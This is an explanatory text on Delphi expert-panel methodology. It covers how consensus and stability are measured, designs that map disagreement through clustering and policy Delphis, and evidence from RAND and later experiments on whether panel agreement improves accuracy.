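Organisers can also declare agreement if the interquartile range doesn't exceed a limit. Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck (2021), in *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study*, used a limit of 1 on a seven-point scale. Their panel assessed 17 projections about door-to-door air travel in 2035, and seven passed. The researchers built all three scenarios from these seven, but discussed the most divisive projections separately and considered them valuable findings. They note that a higher limit might have allowed more projections into the scenarios.

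Kendall's W measures how closely experts agree when they rank several items. Suppose m experts rank n items. The organisers add up the ranks each item receives, subtract the average total from each total, square the differences and add them to get S. Then W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)). W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if the totals are all equal. Researchers often read 0.7 or more as strong agreement.

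That reading can hide a split over the most important choice. For example, ten of the city's experts might rank a road charge first, trams second and removing parking third, while the other ten put trams first, the charge second and removing parking third. The rank totals are then 30, 30 and 60, averaging 40. S is 100 + 100 + 400 = 600, so W = 7,200 / 9,600 = 0.75. The experts all rank removing parking last, but they are evenly divided on what should come first. Few studies would run into this problem, because only 2 per cent of those Schifano and Niederberger reviewed used Kendall's W or a similar statistic.

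### Ten against ten

The differences between the criteria matter most when a panel is split into camps. Suppose the city's experts rate the statement "The city should introduce a road charge by 2030" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten answer 2 and ten answer 4. The median is 3, halfway between the two middle answers. Nobody chose 3, although every expert's answer is within one point of it.

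A second panel in which five experts answer 2, ten answer 3 and five answer 4 would have the same median and mean as the first.

| Criterion | Ten 2s and ten 4s | Five 2s, ten 3s and five 4s |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% in one category | No (50%) | No (50%) |
| At least 75% in two adjacent categories | No (50%) | Yes (75%) |
| At least 75% within one point of the median | Yes (100%) | Yes (100%) |
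| Interquartile range of 1 or less | No (2) | Yes (1) |
| Interquartile range of 2 or less | Yes (2) | Yes (1) |

The first panel has ten supporters of road charges, ten opponents and no one who is neutral, but organisers who counted answers near the median would report that all twenty were neutral. Defining consensus as an interquartile range of 2 or less would give the same false result. That limit would be stricter on a ten-point scale, so organisers shouldn't borrow a limit from a study with a different scale.

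The first panel fails both percentage rules and the stricter interquartile range. The second panel also fails the single-category rule, so that rule can't distinguish a divided group from a mostly neutral one. Counting the pairs of experts who gave the same answer is even worse. The divided first panel scores higher, with 90 of the 190 possible pairs matching (47 per cent) against 65 (34 per cent) in the second, because this measure ignores how far apart the non-matching answers are.

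Percentages alone don't show why experts agree, so Speed and Metwally counted a consensus as strong only if at least 75 per cent of the panel chose ratings at the same end of the scale (4–5 or 1–2) and their reasons were clearly shared. If panel members supported a road charge for conflicting reasons, as the public health specialist and the haulage operator did, their agreement would not count as strong even if it met the 75 per cent threshold.

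The length of the scale can also change the result. Schifano and Niederberger cite a comparison by Lange and colleagues of scales with three, five and nine points, all with a 75 per cent threshold for consensus. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least. The definitions of consensus also counted different numbers of points as agreement, so part of the difference probably came from the definitions rather than from the experts.

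### How often studies state a rule

A consensus criterion offers some protection against wishful reading if the organisers choose it before they see the answers, but many do not. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published in English between 2000 and 2009. Ninety-eight claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, and 64 set the definition in advance. The most common definition was percentage agreement, which 25 studies used, and the median threshold was 75 per cent.

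In 86 of the 100 studies, the researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those 86 had specified a threshold beforehand. Some of the other 44 panels may have agreed very closely, but a reader can't rule out that the researchers defined agreement after seeing the results. The sample is now old and may not represent current practice. Schifano and Niederberger's newer figures can't show whether reporting has improved, because their sample included only studies that stated a criterion.

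Von der Gracht found a lack of rigour in how Delphi researchers measured consensus, including errors in statistical tests and their assumptions. Under the CREDES checklist for Delphi studies, which *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* reproduces, organisers should set a criterion for consensus in advance unless the study is exploratory. They should also decide in advance what to do with a question on which the panel does not agree. This second step matters as much as the first, because repeating the question puts pressure on the experts who disagree.

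### Stability

A panel with a real disagreement may never meet a consensus criterion, so organisers need another reason to stop. Most stop after a set number of rounds, as 70 studies did in Diamond and colleagues' sample. Only 23 linked the decision to stop to consensus. In 1979, Dajani, Sincoff and Talley proposed the better rule of stopping once the answers are stable.

One way to apply the rule is a chi-squared test, which compares how many panelists chose each category in one round with the numbers in the next. *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection* (Kalaian and Kasim, 2012) describes another, in which the organisers calculate the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for each round and see how much it changes. If ten panelists answer 2 and ten answer 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the coefficient is 0.33. If the second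 round produces the same answers, the change is zero, and there is little point in holding a third.

Each half of the panel has now read the other half's reasons and kept its view. The disagreement is therefore less likely than it was after the first round to come from a misreading or missing evidence, and more likely to come from different causal models or values. The council can respond by paying for a trial road closure or by putting the choice to voters. Similarly, Adelson and Aroni wrote in 1975 that disagreement can show where problems may lurk and where people need more information.

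Some statistical advice on when to stop blurs the difference between consensus and stability. Kalaian and Kasim treat a near-zero change in the coefficient of variation as a sign of both, and recommend dropping the question from later rounds. The evenly divided panel would therefore count as having agreed. They also say that a coefficient above 1 indicates scattered answers, but twenty experts using a scale from 1 to 5 can't produce one. Ten 1s and ten 5s, for example, give only 0.67.

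Their example of a paired t-test, which checks whether the average answer has changed, has a similar problem. In their invented data, eleven experts rate a question twice, and the mean rises from 2.73 to 3.55. The difference is not significant (p = 0.18), so Kalaian and Kasim conclude that the answers changed little and that the organisers should remove the question. But ten of the eleven experts changed their answers, three of them by three points, and the standard deviation grew from 1.10 to 1.57. Kalaian and Kasim advise against such tests for panels of fewer than 30, and with only eleven people, a non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing changed.

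Agreement can be unstable too. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* tracks one statement through three rounds, in which 82, 100 and then 92 per cent of the panel agreed or strongly agreed. Organisers who had stopped after two rounds would have reported unanimity. The drop is tiny, since one person accounts for 8 percentage points in a panel of twelve, but a panel that small also gave little evidence for reporting unanimity.

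One solution is to require both agreement and stability. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* defines consensus as endorsement by at least 75 per cent of the panel in two consecutive ratings. This rule guards against counting a brief majority as consensus. Organisers would still need a matching rule for stable disagreement, or they would have no good way to report the ten-to-ten split.

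### How panel size changes the score

Birko and colleagues used a computer simulation of a three-round Delphi to see how much a consensus score depends on things other than what the experts think. The program gave every expert a random first-round answer on a scale from 1 to 10. It then looked for clusters of popular answers, each spanning up to three points on the scale, and moved each expert's answer towards the average of the nearest cluster.

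How far an expert moved depended on a conformity index between 0 and 1. The new answer was a weighted average of the cluster's average and the expert's old answer, rounded to a whole number, with the index as the weight on the cluster's average. If an expert had answered 8 and the nearby cluster averaged 6, the new answer would be 8 with an index of 0, 7 with an index of 0.5, and 6 with an index of 1.

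Birko and colleagues used a standard set-up of 20 experts, 12 questions and a conformity index of 0.5. They varied one of these at a time, ran each version 1,000 times and recorded how much the median score changed on each of nine measures. Varying the number of questions from 6 to 40 made almost no difference. Varying the number of experts from 6 to 50 changed the interquartile range by 0.396 of its maximum, or about 3.6 points on the ten-point scale. The next most sensitive measure, the share of experts in the most popular cluster, changed by 0.130.

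A limit of 1 or 2 points would look arbitrary beside a shift of 3.6, so the result is a reason not to compare interquartile ranges from panels of very different sizes. The size of the effect in practice is less clear, because real experts don't start with random answers and they respond to arguments, which the simulation leaves out. Birko and colleagues also report the size of the changes but not their direction, so a small panel can't use the figures to judge whether its range is likely to be too wide or too narrow.

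Conformity had the opposite pattern. Raising the index from 0 to 1 changed Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, by 0.504, but changed the interquartile range by only 0.083. This is probably because the simulated experts could form more than one cluster. If half of them settle near 3 and the other half near 8, more of them give identical answers, but the middle half of the panel's answers still spans the gap. The interquartile range is therefore fairly good at showing that two tight clusters haven't merged, although it is sensitive to panel size.

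A good measure of agreement should change when experts move closer together, even if they do so out of conformity, but organisers can influence how much they conform. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed more than 75 per cent agreement. Since 75 per cent is also a common threshold for consensus, a panel that learns it has just passed the threshold may well pass it by a wider margin in the next round, even if nobody has offered a new argument.

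## Delphi designs that map disagreement

Some organisers design a Delphi study to find out how and why experts disagree. Murray Turoff introduced the first design of this kind, the policy Delphi, in 1969. Until then, most Delphi studies had put technical questions to groups of similar experts and sought consensus. Turoff wanted a panel to produce the strongest possible opposing views on how to resolve a policy question.

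*The Policy Delphi* (Turoff, 1975) argues that a policy question has no experts, only "informed advocates and referees". A traffic engineer can estimate how far a road charge would cut traffic. But whether the city should introduce the charge also depends on who would pay and what they would get in return, and the engineer has no more authority on that than a shopkeeper. The engineer's estimate can still support one side of the argument. If an analysis could settle the matter to everyone's satisfaction, Turoff would no longer call it a policy question.

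He also assumes that decision-makers want to see all the options, with the evidence for each, rather than have a panel decide for them. On this view, leaving the choice to a councillor who knows less about traffic than the experts is not a serious problem. She has to weigh the competing interests anyway, and will probably do it better if she has read the best case against the option she prefers. But the assumption doesn't always hold, since a council that has already chosen a road charge may want the experts' backing more than their arguments.

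Turoff expected a policy Delphi to inform committees, not replace them. He thought committees in large organisations had stopped airing real disagreements, partly because they were too big and partly because junior members could not advocate anything until their superiors had cleared it. An anonymous panel of ten to fifty people could first set out the positions without anyone having to take one publicly. A small committee would then use the results to work out a policy.

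### Turoff's stages and scales

A policy Delphi has six stages. The organisers formulate the question, collect the options and ask the panelists for their initial positions, which show what they already agree on, what they consider unimportant and where they disagree. The panelists then give their reasons for disagreeing, evaluate each other's reasons and reconsider the options.

In principle this takes five rounds. Most organisers keep to three or four by preparing the obvious questions and a first list of options themselves, and by asking for positions and assumptions in the first round. But the options panelists add then get less scrutiny than those on the organisers' list.

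Panelists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and confidence:

| Scale | Applies to | Answers, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Very desirable, desirable, undesirable, very undesirable |
| Feasibility | Options | Definitely feasible, possibly feasible, possibly unfeasible, definitely unfeasible |
| Importance | Arguments | Very important, important, slightly important, unimportant |
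| Confidence | Arguments | Certain, reliable, risky, unreliable |

Turoff defines each rating so that panelists use the words in roughly the same way. For example, a "definitely feasible" option needs no further research, faces no political obstacles and is acceptable to the public. An argument is "risky" if the panelist would not base a decision on it alone.

The paired scales separate judgements that a single rating would mix up. A panelist may not believe the argument that a road charge would ruin the shops in the centre, but still rate it as very important because the shopkeepers believe it. Options that the panel finds desirable but unfeasible usually provoke a lot of discussion, which can lead to new options. If national law forbids road charges, for instance, someone may suggest a levy on office parking.

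None of the scales has a neutral answer, although panelists can always decline to judge. Turoff thought that neutral answers added little to a policy debate and wanted panelists to think until they could take a side. But a scale without a midpoint can make a panel look divided when it isn't. In the earlier example, five experts answered 2, ten answered 3 and five answered 4. Without the 3, the ten neutral experts would have to lean one way or decline to answer. If they split evenly, the panel would be ten against ten, and the organisers couldn't tell it from one that was really divided.

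A policy Delphi can estimate the consequences and acceptability of options as well as list them. Turoff notes that this works only if the organisers can tell whether panelists disagree because they lack information or because their interests differ. He also concedes that people aren't always aware of their own motives. The method therefore needs capable organisers, and he recommends a team of at least two, one of whom knows the subject without being committed to a position. They can expect the second questionnaire to contain five to ten times as much written material as the first, and they have to condense it without favouring a side.

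### Later variants

Osmo Kuusi, a Finnish futures researcher, developed the argument Delphi in the 1990s. It focuses more on panelists' reasons than on their ratings. Organisers typically begin with interviews, then circulate the arguments anonymously and ask the other panelists to support or challenge them. A well-argued minority view can therefore shape the results.

Kuusi also thought that people without formal expertise could belong on a panel if they represented a group with a stake in the question. He and his colleagues later devised the expertise matrix, a grid that lists each candidate's competences, interests and background. It helps organisers see which perspectives are missing before they send invitations.

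Petri Tapio, another Finnish researcher, warns in *Disaggregative policy Delphi* (2003) that researchers may build scenarios from their own views and oversimplify what the panel told them. In a study of Finnish transport policy, he tried to make the choice of scenarios depend more on the data by using cluster analysis, a family of statistical methods for grouping similar answers. The organisers of a disaggregative Delphi build one scenario from each cluster, taking its numbers from the ratings and estimates and its storyline from the written comments. In *The unholy marriage?*, Tapio, Paloniemi and colleagues (2011) reviewed seven Finnish studies of this kind and found combining numbers and text difficult but worthwhile.

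Martin Steinert's dissensus Delphi, published in 2009, uses an online exchange to explore opposing opinions, so the organisers don't need to keep asking until the panel converges. Warth and colleagues, who studied the future of electric vehicles in 2013, used a more conventional questionnaire and examined the disagreement afterwards. They checked whether the answers had two peaks, whether a few outliers caused the spread, whether stakeholder groups answered differently and whether panelists rated the futures they wanted as more likely. These checks are useful because the same interquartile range could come from two opposing camps or from wishful thinking.

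### Current practice and guidance

Researchers have used policy Delphis on topics from horse welfare to European AI governance. In *The art in policy Delphi practice*, Vicente Oliva (2026) reviewed 164 studies, identified fourteen decisions that organisers face, and described each as a trade-off.

Although the policy Delphi is meant to value divergence, researchers still apply agreement thresholds to it, ranging from 51 per cent to 75–80 per cent. Vicente Oliva thinks that unstated ideas about which views are credible often bias the results towards agreement, and she advises organisers to make clear whether their study values consensus or divergence. Some researchers recommend setting the threshold at the design stage, which provides the safeguard of a rule fixed in advance, but she notes that setting it after the first round is often more convenient.

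Only 55 of the published studies gave details of who was on the panel, and only nine combined stakeholders, researchers and policy managers. Without knowing who took part, readers can't tell whether a study covered the main opposing positions or only those of one profession.

Organisers also face trade-offs over briefing and anonymity. A mixed panel may need a briefing, but a briefing can also push it towards a conclusion, so Vicente Oliva recommends that organisers justify and disclose the material. Anonymity protects people with unpopular opinions, while an open workshop may produce a richer discussion. Oliva suggests that organisers can combine the two if the workshop doesn't compromise panelists' independence. Anonymity may work less well in societies that value visible consensus.

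### Clustering six answers

Suppose six experts estimate what share of trips in a city people will make by car in 2050. They answer 10, 15, 20, 60, 65 and 70 per cent. Both the median and the mean are 40 per cent, but none of the experts expects a share close to that. Planning for 40 per cent might leave the city with too few tram lines if the first three experts are right, or too few roads if the other three are.

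Hierarchical clustering starts with each answer in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The organisers need a rule for measuring the distance between clusters. Under the furthest-neighbour rule, the distance between two clusters is the largest distance between any member of one and any member of the other.

1. The smallest gaps are 5 points. The method merges 10 with 15, and 60 with 65. (It could equally start with 15 and 20, or with 65 and 70, without affecting the final two clusters.)
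2. The answer of 20 is at most 10 points from the members of the first pair, and 70 is at most 10 points from the members of the second. The method adds each to its nearest pair.
3. Two clusters remain, one with 10, 15 and 20 and the other with 60, 65 and 70. Their furthest members are 60 points apart, so merging them would mean a jump from 10 to 60.

The jump is a good reason to stop at two clusters. Their averages, 15 and 65 per cent, become the central figures for two scenarios.

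The organisers then read the experts' reasons, which can reveal differences that numerical clustering alone would miss. The three low estimates might all assume a dense city with frequent trams, in which case the cluster has a coherent storyline. But one of the three experts might instead expect a long economic crisis in which few people can afford a car. The organisers should probably write up that very different future separately, even though the number is the same.

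Most studies ask about several variables, so each answer is a set of numbers. A common measure of the distance between two answers is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. If two experts differ by 30 points on cars and 40 points on cycling, for example, the distance between them is 50.

### Walking and cycling in Finland

*Towards sustainable mobility* (Kiviluoto, Tapio and colleagues, 2022) applied this procedure to Finnish transport in 2034. The researchers listed 69 experts in an expertise matrix, and 30 of them took part in a real-time Delphi that was open for two weeks in April 2020. The experts extended trend lines for walking, cycling, buses, rail and private cars, once for the future they thought probable and once for a realistic future they wanted. They could comment on each answer.

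The researchers treated the probable and desirable futures as separate cases, so one expert could contribute to two different scenarios. Thirty-two cases had usable answers for all five modes of transport. For each mode, the researchers set the highest answer for 2034 to 100 and scaled the others in proportion. Otherwise, a modest difference in car travel would have outweighed a doubling of cycling, because people travel much further by car. They clustered the cases with the furthest-neighbour rule, compared solutions with two to ten clusters and chose five. They built the storylines from comments by the experts in each cluster on matters such as urban structure, infrastructure and political decisions.

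The scenarios give the following distances in kilometres per person per week:

| Scenario | Walking | Cycling | Bus | Rail | Private car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as Usual Plus | 8.2 | 7.1 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 210.3 |
| The Demise of Bus Transport | 8.5 | 6.9 | 15.3 | 22.4 | 177.5 |
| The Era of Soft Modes | 10.3 | 9.7 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 145.0 |
| Public Transport Serving All | 9.3 | 8.1 | 29.7 | 28.9 | 168.4 |
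| Car-dependent Lifestyles Persist | 6.9 | 5.8 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 221.2 |

The table shows differences that an average of the scenarios would hide. Two scenarios involve large cuts in car travel, but one relies mostly on buses and trains and the other more on walking and cycling, so they call for different investments. Cars still account for between 68 and 82 per cent of the distance travelled in every scenario, which suggests that Finland will need a policy on cleaner cars whichever one comes closest to what happens.

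However, the scenarios mix expectations with wishes. Public Transport Serving All came from only four experts, all describing a future they wanted. They had written so little about it that the researchers filled in the storyline from the same experts' comments on the probable future. The scenario is therefore a sketch of what some experts would like, not a path that part of the panel expects.

The five scenarios also do not cover every end state a city might want to backcast from. The largest cut in car travel is in the Era of Soft Modes, where it falls by more than a third from its 2016 level but apparently by less than half. A city that wanted to halve its traffic would have to add that target to the set.

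### Energy in the United Kingdom

*When experts disagree* (Winskel and Kattirtzi, 2018) reports a policy Delphi with 127 participants on the British energy system in 2040. It describes two kinds of transition. In one, existing companies and infrastructure adapt, and large national systems remain important. In the other, new technologies and business models largely displace existing companies and infrastructure, and the system becomes much more decentralised.

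The panel agreed on policy priorities and, broadly, on the scale and direction of change, but not on which path the country would take.

Winskel and Kattirtzi distinguish three sources of disagreement. Some experts agreed on which factors mattered but expected them to change in different ways. For example, they agreed that population and travel per person would both affect demand for transport, but disagreed about which would have the greater effect. Others disagreed about how the system works. One thought consumers would "riot in the streets" before giving up their cars and cheap flights, while another saw young people already moving away from car ownership. Others disagreed because they had different values or framed the problem differently, as when they argued over public or private ownership of energy infrastructure.

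Winskel and Kattirtzi suggest that a government's response should depend on whether experts agree and, if not, why. Where experts agree, as on electric cars, policy can concentrate on supporting and monitoring the cars' introduction. Where they disagree about a technical matter, such as how to heat buildings, the government should gather more information. Where experts frame the evidence differently, Winskel and Kattirtzi think more evidence is unlikely to bring agreement, so they recommend making the values explicit and comparing solutions that reflect different ones.

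### Urban travel in Norway

Researchers in Norway looked for disagreement in a panel that seemed largely to agree. They invited 500 experts to a web-based study of urban travel in 2050, and 280 took part. The experts rated the likelihood of 16 statements on a five-point scale, then saw the average answer and could revise their own. Only about 6 per cent revised their answer to a typical statement.

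The researchers counted a standard deviation below 1.0 as high consensus, and nearly all the statements met this criterion. But the panel thought it fairly likely that larger cities would ban petrol and diesel cars, and also that the country would expand the motorways between them. The researchers took this as a sign that the averages combined different outlooks. This is weak evidence, since electric cars need motorways too.

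They then used factor analysis, which finds statements that the same people tend to rate high or low. The analysis suggested three visions. In "Controlled mobility", governments restrict private cars and build up public transport, with strict security at stations. In "Technopolis", mobile technology changes how people plan and use their journeys. In "Shared mobility", car-sharing and city bikes replace many private cars, more because citizens want a greener city than because the government forces them.

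Factor analysis groups statements rather than experts, so one Norwegian expert could find all three visions likely. The Finnish method, by contrast, groups complete answers. The three factors account for only about 40 per cent of the variation in the Norwegian ratings. The study shows that a low standard deviation on each statement doesn't rule out different outlooks across a whole questionnaire, but it doesn't show that Norwegian experts are deeply divided.

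### Who chooses the number of clusters?

Tapio introduced clustering to limit the influence of the researcher's own views, but the researcher still decides how many clusters to keep. Kiviluoto and colleagues chose five because the clusters were distinct, fairly homogeneous and clearly relevant to policy. Policy relevance is a judgement about usefulness, and another team might have chosen four or six.

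The choice is usually harder than it is with the six answers about car trips. Suppose a seventh expert answers 40 per cent. The furthest member of each cluster is 30 points away from her, so the furthest-neighbour rule doesn't determine which cluster she joins. The scenarios average 21 and 65 per cent if she joins the low cluster, and 15 and 59 per cent if she joins the high one. The organisers could also give her a scenario of her own.

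Defenders of clustering can reply that the choice is at least visible, because the organisers can publish the distances at which clusters merged and readers can see what a different number of clusters would have produced. This is an improvement on scenarios that a researcher has assembled from memory and comments. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, describes a newer method, fuzzy clustering, in which an item can belong to several clusters to different degrees. Researchers tried it in a study of the future of families in north-east Italy. It would avoid forcing the seventh expert into one cluster, although someone would still have to decide how many scenarios to write.

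Organisers can test how stable the groups are by repeating the analysis with a different distance rule and by leaving out one expert at a time. If the same two or three groups keep appearing, the scenarios probably reflect real differences in the answers. Organisers can also show the draft scenarios to the panel and ask each expert which one, if any, resembles their view. If many experts say that none does, the organisers need to re-examine the data.

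### Disagreement or noise?

A wide spread may also mean that the experts don't know the answer. In Winskel and Kattirtzi's count of cited evidence, 652 of the 1,006 entries (65 per cent) named no source. Another 181 referred only to current trends, and 37 to academic work. The Finnish researchers had to discard the answers for 2022 because many participants seemed to have missed that year's point on the trend line. Mistakes and guesses like these could produce differences that don't reflect rival views of the future.

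Clustering can't filter them out, because it produces clusters from almost any data. If six experts had answered 10, 22, 34, 46, 58 and 70 per cent, their estimates would be evenly spaced, with no sign of two camps. The furthest-neighbour rule could still divide them into a group of four averaging 28 per cent and a pair averaging 64, and an organiser who wanted two scenarios could base them on those groups.

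An answer without a source isn't necessarily a guess, though. Experts who have worked on heating for twenty years may know a lot that they don't cite in a comment box. And if the spread comes from ignorance, pushing the panel towards the median hides the ignorance without reducing it. A city would be better off knowing that its experts have little idea how many people will drive in 2050, since it could then avoid investments that depend on one figure.

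Two checks can help separate disagreement from noise. If the organisers repeat the question and the same experts fall into the same clusters again, random error is a less likely explanation (this is the stability test applied to groups). In a study with many variables, the organisers can also shuffle the experts' answers to each question separately and rerun the clustering. If the shuffled data give equally tight clusters, the original clusters are weak evidence of real groups. This second check would be worth doing for the Finnish study, which clustered just 32 cases using ten numbers each, one for each of five modes of transport in two different years.

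Organisers can also test the clusters by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the numbers to assign each expert's written reasons to one. If she does no better than chance, the clusters probably don't represent different ways of thinking. If she succeeds, the organisers can look for the assumption that separates the groups and, where possible, an observation that would test it.

### The weight of extreme answers

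The third objection is that clustering can be unfair to the majority. If nineteen experts estimate the car's share at 60 to 70 per cent and one says 10, clustering will put that one expert in her own group. A report with one scenario at 10 and another at 65 would then give her as much space as the other nineteen combined. Scenarios are not estimates of likelihood, but a reader who sees two side by side may well assume they are equally likely.

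Extreme answers can also distort a scenario built from a cluster's average. If the expert who answered 70 in the panel of six had said 100, the panel's median would have stayed at 40, but the average of the high cluster would have risen from 65 to 75. Panelists who know how the organisers build the scenarios could exploit this by exaggerating. This is a real risk in a policy Delphi, because Turoff deliberately recruits advocates. Using each cluster's median would reduce the risk, since the high scenario would then stay at 65.

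Still, organisers have good reasons to keep an answer that only one expert gives. That expert may know something the others don't, and a future that only one person foresees can matter a lot if it would be very harmful or if a cheap measure would prepare the city for it. The organisers can report how many experts support each scenario, so that readers don't mistake one expert's view for a widely shared one.

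The organisers can also send the lone expert's reasons to the other nineteen and ask how confident they are in her assumptions, and whether her scenario would follow if those assumptions were true. If most doubt the assumptions but accept the reasoning, the scenario is worth keeping as an unlikely possibility. If she misread the question and gave the share of trips by bus, the organisers can correct the answer and drop the scenario.

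## Does agreement in a panel make it more accurate?

If the one expert who expected cars to make up 10 per cent of trips answers 55 per cent in the next round, she may have learned from the other nineteen or given in to them. People who want consensus expect the rounds to share good reasons, so that panelists who were badly wrong learn from those who were nearly right and the panel's answer moves towards the truth. People who want a spread expect the rounds to push panelists to conform, so that the answers bunch around the middle without the middle becoming more accurate. The range shrinks in both cases, so researchers can tell the two apart only by comparing the answers with a known truth.

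### The error of an average

Suppose four experts estimate how many thousand cars enter the city centre on a working day. They answer 20, 40, 60 and 100, and the true figure is 50. Their mean is 55, which is off by 5, so its squared error is 25. The individual errors are 30, 10, 10 and 50, and their squares average 900. The variance of the estimates (their average squared distance from the mean) is 875. The mean's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, or 900 − 875 = 25.

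This holds for any set of estimates. Call the truth T, the mean m and an expert's estimate x. Then x − T = (x − m) + (m − T). Squaring both sides and averaging over all the experts gives:

average of (x − T)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(m − T) × average of (x − m)

Estimates above the mean cancel out those below it, so the average of (x − m) is zero and the last term disappears. Rearranging the rest gives:

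(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)²

The group's squared error is therefore the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Scott Page, an American social scientist, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Changing an estimate usually changes both terms, so more disagreement can make a panel less accurate. If the highest answer were 120 instead of 100, the variance would rise from 875 to 1,400, but the average squared error would rise from 900 to 1,500, and the group's squared error would rise from 25 to 100.

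More agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The table shows three ways in which the four experts could move closer together after feedback.

| | Estimates | Range | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20, 40, 60, 100 | 80 | 900 | 875 | 25 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 37.5, 47.5, 57.5, 77.5 | 40 | 243.75 | 218.75 | 25 |
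| Only the highest moves | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 60 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Only the lowest moves | 40, 40, 60, 100 | 60 | 700 | 600 | 100 |

When everyone moves halfway toward the group's answer, the spread halves and the individual experts get much closer to the truth on average, but the group's answer is as wrong as before. If only the expert with the highest estimate lowers it, the range narrows to 60 and the group's answer becomes exactly right. If only the expert with the lowest estimate raises hers, the range also narrows to 60, but the group's answer ends up twice as far from the truth as before, even though her own estimate has improved.

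In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) argue that a Delphi study can gain accuracy only if the panelists further from the truth change their answers more than those closer to it. Nobody on the panel knows who is further from the truth, so any gain depends on whether feedback still leads those panelists to change their answers more than the others do.

### RAND's almanac questions

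In 1968, Norman Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND ran experiments to test whether agreement makes a panel more accurate (Dalkey, 1969, *The Delphi Method*). Groups of 11 to 30 people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an estimate. After the first round, they saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again.

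After feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Feedback improved 64 per cent of the medians that changed, but only 40 per cent of all medians. None of the eleven groups had more medians worsen than improve. This is decent evidence that feedback helps, though about a quarter of the estimates might get worse if a city used it.

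Dalkey explained part of the gain by comparing "holdouts", who kept their first answer, with "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate to begin with, so the swingers could improve the group's mean just by moving towards the middle. Suppose the experts who answered 40 and 60 cars hold out, while those who answered 20 and 100 move halfway to the mean. The estimates are now 37.5, 40, 60 and 77.5, and their mean has fallen from 55 to 53.75, which is closer to the true figure of 50.

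A median changes only if some panelists cross it, so the students must have done more than drift towards the group. Dalkey described two forces, a "pull of the median" and a much weaker pull of the true answer. A student's distance from the median strongly affected how likely they were to change their answer and by how much. Distance from the truth also had an effect, perhaps because the second round prompted some students to use knowledge they had overlooked in the first.

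The answers converged more than they improved. Before feedback, questions with a wider spread of answers tended to have larger errors. The correlation across individual questions was only 0.26, but when Dalkey grouped questions by spread, average error rose in proportion to it. After feedback, the error was larger for a given spread, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. A narrow range therefore deserves less trust if a panel reached it after feedback than if it started with it, so organisers should publish the spread from the first round along with the last.

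Face-to-face discussion didn't do clearly better. In one comparison on 20 questions, the questionnaire group was more accurate on 13 and the discussion group on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another, small groups discussed the questions after receiving feedback, and the overall median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indices, and forecasts made by the students' usual methods were more accurate for two.

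### Whether reasons help

Sharing reasons did not make answers more accurate in one of Dalkey's experiments with students, although it is the main argument for holding further rounds. Students whose answers fell outside the interquartile range had to explain them, and the whole group saw a summary of these reasons before answering again. A control group saw only the statistics. In an earlier experiment that also used reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse.

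This may reflect the questions more than the value of sharing reasons. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has little useful information to share. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) gave groups a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles. The answers became significantly more accurate, and people changed them more often. In a separate test, each person learned where their own answer ranked in the group. Dalkey had hoped this would weaken the pull of the median, but it worked no better than the usual feedback.

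Rowe and Wright (1996) compared panels that received reasons, panels that received statistics, and panels that answered again without feedback. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. People in the other two groups changed more, but their changes did not improve accuracy as much. An organiser who judged the panels by how quickly they converged would probably have preferred the less useful feedback.

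The same two researchers reviewed the wider literature in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. The comparison with simple averages is more relevant here because it tests whether feedback improves on pooling the first answers. Twelve to two is a good result, but the tally gives small and large improvements equal weight, and many of the studies used students and simplified feedback.

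Rowe and Wright later advised organisers to use five to twenty experts with different kinds of knowledge, and usually two or three rounds. Based on the evidence from RAND, the variety of knowledge probably matters most, since people who all know the same facts have little to teach each other.

### False feedback

If panelists follow the group only because it has information they lack, a made-up group opinion should mislead them. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, tested this by giving a panel false figures as feedback, and the answers moved towards those figures. In a later experiment of this kind, officers considered thirty statements. One group received false statistics on half of them, and a second group on the other half. The organisers largely succeeded in moving the answers to the values they wanted, and more rounds moved them further.

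These experiments show that figures alone can move a panel, since there was no real group opinion behind them. Someone who believes that nineteen colleagues have given a different answer has a good reason to reconsider, because a real median usually does contain information. But the results are a problem for organisers who rely on agreement, or even on stability, because a panel could settle firmly on a number that somebody made up or entered by mistake in the first summary.

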